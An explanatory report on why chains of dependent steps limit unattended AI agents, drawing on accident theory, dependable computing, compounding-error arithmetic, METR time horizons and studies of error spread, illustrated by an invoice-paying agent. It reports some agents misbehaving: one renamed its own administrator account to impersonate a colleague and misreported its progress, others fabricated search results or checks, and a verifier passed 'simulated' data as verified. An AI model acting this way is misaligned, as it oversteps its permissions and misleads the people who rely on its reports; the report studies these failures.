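# How dependence between workflow steps limits unsupervised autonomous AI execution

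## Steps, dependence and coupling in an AI workflow

An AI workflow is a series of steps that an AI system carries out to complete a piece of work, such as paying a bill, repairing a program or settling a customer's complaint. The steps usually depend on one another. A later step may use data from an earlier one, change a file that other work is reading, or be safe only because someone approved something earlier. When there are many such links and they act quickly, a small mistake can affect many later steps before anyone notices it, which limits how much of the work an organisation can leave to the system alone. Most of the vocabulary for these links predates AI agents and comes from computer engineering and the study of industrial accidents.

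A language model by itself only produces text, so a second program has to turn that text into action. This program sends the model a request, finds in the reply which tool to run (a file reader, say, or a bank's payment interface), runs it, puts the result into the next request, and repeats until the work is done. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness. An agent is a language model running in such a loop. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also controls, among other things, what the model sees, where the agent keeps its state (the record of what it has done and learned so far), when checks run and how the agent recovers from failures. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness can hold a request back, and many safeguards depend on this.

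In this report, a step is one decision or tool call whose result later steps can use, and a run is one complete attempt at a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls a run a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking database contains a reservation.

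Joshi describes a stretch of work as watched when a person is there to answer questions. By contrast, a run is defined as unattended when nobody reviews or approves anything before it takes effect. If payments go out overnight and an accountant reads the log the next morning, the run is still unattended.

### An agent that pays invoices

One example will serve throughout. A company has an agent that pays its suppliers, and for each invoice the agent does the following:

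1. It reads an invoice that has arrived by email as a PDF.
2. It extracts the amount and the supplier's bank details.
3. It matches the invoice to the purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price.
4. It updates the supplier record, the database entry that holds the supplier's address and bank account.
5. It schedules the payment.
6. It releases the payment to the bank.
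7. It notifies the supplier.
8. It closes the entry in the ledger, so that the invoice counts as settled.

In practice each of these would take several requests to the model, but the example counts each as one step because later work uses its result as a whole. The company pays many invoices a day, and other payment runs read the same supplier record.

Products of this kind exist, though they may stop at an earlier step. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and drafts a purchase document for a person to review. It also asks for help when, for instance, it finds no matching vendor. The agent in the example also moves money, unattended unless stated otherwise.

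### Five kinds of dependence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions in the engineering of reliable computer systems. It defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects, or would affect, that of A. A dependence therefore exists even before anything has gone wrong. Dependence among the steps of a workflow can arise in five ways.

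The simplest form of dependence is when one step uses another's output. Step 5 schedules the amount that step 2 extracted, so if step 2 gets the amount wrong, step 5 does too. Each further step of this kind adds another chance for the run to go wrong.

Steps can also share memory or files without passing anything to each other. For example, a run that pays for paper in March and a run that pays for toner in April have no steps in common, but if the same supplier sold both, both runs take the account number from that supplier's record. Such links are easy to miss because they do not appear in either run's list of steps.

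Runs that share a resource or credential depend on each other even when they read no common data. Suppose all payment runs log in to the bank with one account. If one run repeats a rejected login until the bank locks the account, the others stop too.

The steps must also happen in the right order and on time. If step 6 comes before step 3, the company pays for goods it may never have ordered. A payment that misses the bank's cut-off time on its due date arrives late, even if the amount and account are right.

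Finally, a step may rely on an earlier approval. A finance manager approves a payment on Monday, when the supplier record shows one bank account. On Tuesday, step 4 changes the account. Step 6 still relies on the approval, which now covers a payment the manager never saw. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and the manager accepted a dependence on the record staying the same, probably without thinking about it.

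### Perrow's normal accidents

The same dependence can be harmless in one system and ruinous in another. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, gave the best-known explanation of why in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two properties, coupling and the kind of interaction between their parts, and later summarized the scheme in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

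Coupling is about how quickly and directly a disturbance in one part reaches another. In a tightly coupled system, as AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, puts it, a process once in motion has to finish within a certain time. Perrow's own list of marks runs roughly like this:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
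| Order | Fixed | Can change |
| Method | Only one way to reach the goal | Alternatives exist |
| Supplies, equipment, people | Little slack | Slack is possible |
| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers built in | Others may happen to be at hand |

Interactions between parts can be linear or complex. An assembly line is linear, so a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it may use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so that two parts far apart in the sequence affect each other. Other signs of complexity in Perrow's list are components that serve several others, feedback loops, and operators who have only indirect information about what is happening.

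The two properties vary independently. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand a failing part and still be unable to stop the failure from spreading to other parts. A university has complex interactions and loose coupling. It can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and it can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

Perrow's argument concerns systems that have both tight coupling and complex interactions, such as nuclear plants. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators, so people build in safeguards against the failures they can foresee. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody foresaw. The safeguards do not cover the combination, and the operators cannot make sense of what they see. Loose coupling would give them time to work it out, but in a tightly coupled system the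 failure spreads before they can. Perrow concluded that such accidents are an inescapable property of the system, and in that sense "normal", however rare they are.

His model case was Three Mile Island, where four failures combined. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted. None of the four failures explains the accident by itself, because each alone would have been a minor event that the staff could easily have handled. The engineering discipline of systems safety, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, likewise traces accidents to a combination of contributing factors rather than to a chain of precursors.

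Perrow distinguished these "system accidents" from component failure accidents, which are far more common and preventable. In *Accidents, Normal* he put the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez in the second group because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. The theory therefore covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow still argued that society should abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

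### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied how some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. According to Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, they looked at nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, and later work reduced the findings to five habits. These organisations study near misses and treat a long quiet spell as a sign of poor vigilance. They keep several kinds of expert on hand so that they don't accept a single interpretation of an odd event by default. A small group watches operations closely at all times. Teams practise improvising. Authority goes to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

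The last habit addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought nearly insoluble. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because responses must be fast and only the people at the top see the whole system. But if interactions are also complex, the system needs local control, because only the people close to a small failure can understand it. High-reliability researchers replied that an organisation can let the people on the spot decide while everyone shares the same goals and safety culture (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*).

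Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations studied in the high-reliability research were neither tightly coupled nor complex in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the hand-offs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. On this reading, the safety of these organisations supports Perrow's theory. But Dulac and colleagues also found Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify systems and decouple them.

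Much of the disagreement is about where to place a few organisations on Perrow's chart, which has no units. Shrivastava and colleagues, as reported by Williams and Yampolskiy, try to settle it by considering how organisations change over time. They argue that in good years, local practice drifts away from written procedure and the parts of the organisation become less tightly coupled. When an emergency suddenly requires those parts to coordinate closely again, people are unprepared, and a normal accident becomes possible only then. This is plausible as history, but it makes either theory hard to refute, because someone can always say afterwards that the organisation had drifted.

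Perrow and Dulac and colleagues agree that designers can make a system safer by loosening its coupling, and for an AI workflow this practical agreement matters more than their dispute. A company that builds an invoice agent, for example, can choose to hold each payment for a day instead of sending it at once. The high-reliability findings are harder to apply because they describe what alert people do during the work, and in an unattended run those people are absent until the effects have taken hold. Dietterich wanted AI systems to monitor for anomalies and near misses themselves, and argued against deploying AI where the surrounding human organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

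### Fault, error and failure

Perrow used "failure" for anything that breaks, whereas dependable computing distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. Avizienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years. A weakness in reading one typeface, for example, matters only when an invoice in that typeface arrives. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, and so never cause a failure. Containing errors is worthwhile because there is an interval between the wrong state and the wrong result in which something can catch the error.

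Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the terms fault, error and failure to agents, and one of their cases shows why all three are needed. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The candidate fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The errors were the renamed account and the agent's belief that it had asked Alex. The failure was that the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the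 agent, and the account kept its false name afterwards.

Wang and colleagues point to three old problems that take a new form with language-model agents. The first concerns retries. When an ordinary program gets no reply from a bank, it can resend the same request with the same identifier, called an idempotence key, so that the bank discards the duplicate. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch, and may give the payment reference as "March stationery" where it first gave an invoice number. If the software derives the key from the request's content, the two keys will no longer match. The bank could then pay twice, because the first payment may have gone through and only the reply been lost. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, naive retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

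An agent's stored notes and summaries can be false and still pass conventional integrity checks, which confirm only that nothing has altered an item since it was saved. If a summary turns "not checked" into "verified", it will pass these checks, and later steps will build on it. People also enter wrong data into sound databases, but an agent records its own conclusions and reads them back as facts, often many times within one run.

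The remaining problem is that an agent's actions affect services it does not control. Restoring the agent's saved state does not reverse a payment it has already sent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers of distributed databases have long known this, but add that agent frameworks often keep no record of which external actions an agent has already taken. After a restart, such an agent may be unable to determine whether it has sent a payment.

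### One misread digit

Suppose the invoice is a poor scan, and in step 2 the agent reads a 7 in the supplier's account number as a 1. Account numbers of this type have no check digits, so the wrong number looks valid. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong number in the run's working data is the error. So far, the error exists only in that data.

Step 3 does not catch the wrong account number. The purchase order lists goods, quantities and prices but no bank account, so the match succeeds and the invoice is marked as matched with the wrong number still in it. In step 4 the agent compares the invoice with the supplier record and sees that the two account numbers differ. Because suppliers sometimes change banks, the agent assumes the invoice is newer and overwrites the correct number in the record.

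From this point on, the error can affect other runs. Other invoices from the same supplier may have no bank details, and the runs that pay them rely on the record. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the record is now an external fault for each of those runs. One of them may even send its payment to the bank before the original run does, and pay the wrong account although it read its own invoice correctly.

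Step 5 copies the wrong number into the payment schedule. For this invoice, the error becomes a failure when step 6 sends the money. Step 7 tells the supplier that payment is on its way, so the supplier may not question the missing money for a few days. Step 8 closes the ledger entry, which removes the open item that might have led an accountant to look again, and the transcript shows all eight steps as successful.

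In Perrow's terms, this case is closer to the dam than to Three Mile Island. There was one fault, easy to trace afterwards, and it did damage because nothing between step 2 and step 6 allowed time to notice it. Suppose instead that the wrong account number matches no existing account. The bank returns the money two days later, and a different agent, which sorts incoming payments, sees the supplier's name on the payment and books it as a refund for returned goods. That is a reasonable guess from the little information the agent has, and it would usually be right. The ledger now shows that the invoice was paid and the goods were sent back, with no open item for the supplier, who is still waiting for the money.

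## How the chance of success falls as dependent steps are added

The misread digit spoiled one invoice. Before the company lets the agent work unattended, it also needs to know how often a run will contain an error like this, which takes only a short calculation when every step must succeed.

If each step has probability p of being right when every step before it was right, all n steps are right with probability p^n. An invoice agent that is 99% accurate at each of its eight steps finishes about 92% of invoices without an error, so a company that pays 200 invoices a day can expect about 15 with errors each day. At the same accuracy, a 100-step workflow succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step brings that to about 90%.

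The chance that a whole chain succeeds equals the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on to the end. This holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. If these conditional chances all equal p, the product for n steps is p^n. The formula therefore doesn't require the steps to be independent, although people often read it that way.

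In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can chain before its success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy per step, success falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. For whole runs to succeed 99% of the time, a workflow can have at most one step at 99% accuracy and ten at 99.9%.

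The value of n is easy to underestimate. The invoice run has eight steps, but step 6 also relies on a supplier record that earlier runs wrote. If 12 earlier updates to that record all had to be right as well, n is 20, and the success rate falls from 92% to 82%.

### Repair

Suppose a check between steps, or a vote among several attempts at the same step, catches a fraction r of the errors and fully corrects them before the next step uses the result. Each step then leaves an uncorrected error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so the run succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the uncorrected error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors, and a 100-step run's chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. If only half the errors are caught, it rises to 61%.

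If a check flags the wrong account number only after step 4, changing the number in the payment run does not fully correct the error, because the supplier record is still wrong.

### Correlated failures

Dependence between steps, such as step 5 using the amount from step 2, differs from correlation between their failures. Failures are correlated when they tend to occur in the same runs, for example because a poor scan makes both the amount and the supplier's name hard to read.

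For a given average accuracy, positive correlation of this kind usually makes a chain more likely to succeed. Suppose half of all runs start from clean scans and never fail, while the other half start from poor scans and fail 2% of the time at each step. The average step is still 99% accurate. Over 100 steps, all of the clean runs and 13% of the poor ones succeed, so the overall success rate is 57%, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The rate is higher because the errors are concentrated in runs that would mostly have failed anyway. If all 100 steps always failed together, the chain would succeed 99% of the time. At the other extreme, if every run contained exactly one bad step, the average step would still be 99% accurate, but no run would succeed. Average step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of whole runs unless it is also known how the errors cluster.

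Measurements show this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If each attempt independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. The measured rate is higher, probably because some tasks are easy for the model and it succeeds at them nearly every time.

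### Ord's half-life model and its correction

Few published measurements count steps. The best-known measurements, from the nonprofit METR, instead use the time a task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon may need far less than 10 hours to complete a 10-hour task.

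The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of human-equivalent work. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life:

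S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is p^n with time in place of steps, and Ord gave the same reason for it, that a long task may consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of T50, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth, and each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which is a ratio of a quarter instead of a third but within the margin of error.

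A constant hazard fitted the human data less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis that adds one parameter, the shape k:

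S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k = 1, this is the same as the half-life model. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimated k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had much lower hazard throughout the task than older ones, but nearly the same k.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives these results:

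| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

With the correction, the agent does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicted. But the estimate of how long a task it can complete 99% of the time falls from nine minutes to half a minute, which is a problem for uses that need high reliability, such as an invoice agent.

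### Why the 99% horizon is uncertain

The 31 seconds is not a reliable estimate. The 0.4 seconds for humans is shorter than any real task, which suggests that the curve has been extended far beyond the data. METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls with task length. According to Ord, it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does. The two curves nearly agree around the middle but differ at the ends, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic's. At that ratio, the 31 seconds in the example would become about 10 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but concludes that the data are not enough to choose between them.

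More data of the current kind would not be enough to estimate a 99% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could dominate the result. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 consecutive runs without a failure.

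Occasional failures on short tasks can inflate a model's estimated time horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve too shallow, and a shallow curve overstates success on long tasks.

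METR's data do not show that agents become steadier once they are well into a task, though a falling hazard may seem to suggest it. METR records whether each attempt passed or failed, not when it failed, so the hazard comes from comparing different tasks of different lengths. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord explained how the hazard could appear to fall. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, each can have a constant hazard while the average over all of them falls, because the hard tasks drop out early, as with the clean and poor scans. METR's data are certainly mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

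The time a task takes a person may also be a poor substitute for a count of its steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as difficult for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

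### METR's current horizons

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is the usual 50% horizon, the models fail at half of tasks that long.

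The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is clearest for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which led METR's ranking in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth as long. The half-life model predicts a third. Some of the difference probably comes from the shallow fitted curve, since other reasonable fits for recent models lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

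Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that it contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. Having so few failures to fit makes the estimates imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

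The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

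Real work may give much shorter horizons than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is uncertain because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, and because he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of model capability. But the gap is about two orders of magnitude, so it would remain large even if these figures were considerably wrong. METR's chart is therefore a poor substitute for testing an invoice agent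 on a company's own invoices.

### Self-conditioning

Experiments that follow agents step by step suggest that the hazard rises rather than falls. Sinha and colleagues built a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it was given one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the total kept by Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested in this way, was correct in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

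Accuracy per turn fell even though the researchers judged each update separately, so that a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the ordinary effect of a long context, while very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, and it fell for the very large models too. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

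Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out their working before they answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations, or that the models may not use their earlier answers, which their written working never mentioned. Deleting the history also helped the models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without written working could do no more than six.

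Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, cannot lower the strict success rate. That rate counts a run as a success only if every step is right, so the run has already failed at the first mistake. Self-conditioning does harm when errors can be repaired, because one mistake becomes several and there are more to find. A corrected error that stays visible in the agent's history might also make the next one more likely. The danger is probably smaller for current reasoning models, though the evidence for that comes from tests on adding up numbers.

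Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found that accuracy fell during long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The study tested nine models, most of them old or small by current standards, on four synthetic tasks. In 28 of the 36 model-task combinations, geometric decay fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But the 0.44 includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error, so the decline does not show that an agent with no errors so far becomes more likely to make one as the run continues.

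One of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence that the success rate per step can fall as a chain gets longer. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one without seeing the next in advance. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four hops, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. If it had been as reliable over the second eight hops as over the first, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16. An estimate based on a constant success rate p per step can miss such a sharp drop, and a test that stopped at four hops would not have shown it.

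Mittal found that shortening the agent's context made the chance of success fall faster as steps were added, but Sinha found that deleting history helped. The effect may depend on whether the deleted text contained mistakes or information the agent still needed.

### Decay by domain

Khanal and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks. They wrote the tasks in three domains and four lengths, from under 5 minutes of a person's time to over two hours, and gave each one to ten open-weight models, three times with each of two harnesses. The average success rate was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% and 51% on the next two lengths, and 52% on the longest. Success rates fell much less for the strongest models than for the weakest. DeepSeek V3 went from 93% to 80%, and Mistral Nemo from 54% to 8%.

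The domains differed more than the averages suggest. The table gives the mean score with partial credit for finished subtasks:

| Domain | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The row for document processing is nearly flat because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. People spend much of that time reading, which a model does in one step. The invoice agent also processes documents, so this result is mildly encouraging for its first three steps. It has little bearing on the later steps, where the agent changes records and moves money.

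Success rates can differ between domains even at the same number of steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes robot agents in simulation that reliably complete a single movement but fail completely at three in a row, while web agents can still succeed over comparable numbers of steps. It is therefore not safe to assume that a per-step accuracy measured in one kind of work applies to another.

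Khanal and colleagues also argue that reliability falls faster than p^n because errors are positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But at a given average accuracy, this correlation raises the success rate, because errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs free of errors. For success to fall faster than p^n, later steps must be riskier even when all earlier steps succeeded, or longer tasks must be made of harder steps. The finding itself is also doubtful. For the model Qwen3 30B, they take the tasks of 30 to 120 minutes to be four times as long as the shortest ones, predict 33% success and observe 22%. Yet 30 minutes is already six times the upper limit of the shortest group, and six times the length would predict 19%, which is lower than the observed rate.

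### LeCun's argument from exponential error

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that today's language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, have no future. If each token has a chance e of making a correct answer impossible, an answer of T tokens has a (1 − e)^T chance of being right, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, after about 700. Sinha and colleagues cite a slide of his from March 2023 headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the idea to a paper from 2022.

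Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda lists its assumptions, which are that the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be recovered. GPT-5's 2,176 additions cast some doubt on these assumptions. If no error could be recovered, an 80% success rate would require fewer than one error in about 9,700 additions, and an even lower error rate per token, since the model writes many tokens for each addition. Either the model's error rate was tiny or it corrected its own errors as it worked, and both possibilities weaken LeCun's conclusion.

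Sinha and colleagues argue that the exponent that makes long tasks hard also makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on a short test, but it multiplies by ten the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success. LeCun's formula implies failure at some length for any fixed error rate, but it doesn't imply that the rate will stay fixed.

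Miranda's alternative model allows for recovery. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability ρ. In the long run, the agent is on track a share ρ/(e + ρ) of the time. With e = 1% and ρ = 20%, that share is 95% however long the run, whereas LeCun's formula would give 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. Miranda proposes fitting both models to systems that have a strict external checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and leaves open which would fit better.

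This kind of recovery requires that mistakes can be undone. The invoice agent can recover at any point up to step 5 if it finds the wrong account number and repairs everything that number has affected. After step 6 the money has been sent, and noticing the mistake doesn't bring it back. LeCun's exponential decline then applies again, with payments in place of tokens. If repair within each run leaves only one wrong payment in 1,000, a company that sends 200 payments a day has an 82% chance of a day without a wrong payment, and less than a 2% chance of a month of 20 working days without one.

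## How an early error spreads through a run and between agents

A wrong account number becomes harder to find and repair as an invoice run goes on, because the error changes form as it moves. Suppose one of the company's agents reads the invoices, another keeps the supplier records and a third makes the payments. The reading agent misreads a digit in a supplier's account number. The records agent sees that the number differs from the one on file, plans an update, and tells the paying agent that the supplier has changed banks. Its message doesn't include the scanned invoice, which could disprove this. The paying agent acts on the message, and the failure becomes visible only when the supplier asks where its money is.

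### From a false belief to a visible failure

Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. An annotator read each run's whole log and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the steps that reused the wrong state, any evidence against that state, and any response to it.

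In the Who&When runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run. The visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of about two thirds of the run, and in one case it came 126 steps later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first damaged the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

The most common fault, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent fabricated something, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out. Misread or dropped observations, like the misread digit, accounted for 11%. These tended to take longer to come to light, a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications, although the 8.5 figure comes from only ten runs.

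Errors usually started as a belief, spread to another agent in a message, and then led to an action. The renamed-account case, which is not one of the 95 runs, had the same steps in a different order. The agent renamed the account, sent its question to the wrong colleague, and then believed that Alex Turner had received it. Two of the results it saw along the way contained evidence of the mistake, but it never acted on either.

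Where a failure becomes visible is a poor guide to where it began. Each run in Who&When is labelled with a decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin before that step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step only acted on it. In 44 of the 95 runs, a verifier had approved something wrong, but the failures in those runs had five different kinds of origin, including wrong decisions, fabrications and garbled handovers between agents.

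Some of the visible failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators had blamed a different agent, mostly the one that browsed the web.

### Evidence that no agent used

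In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

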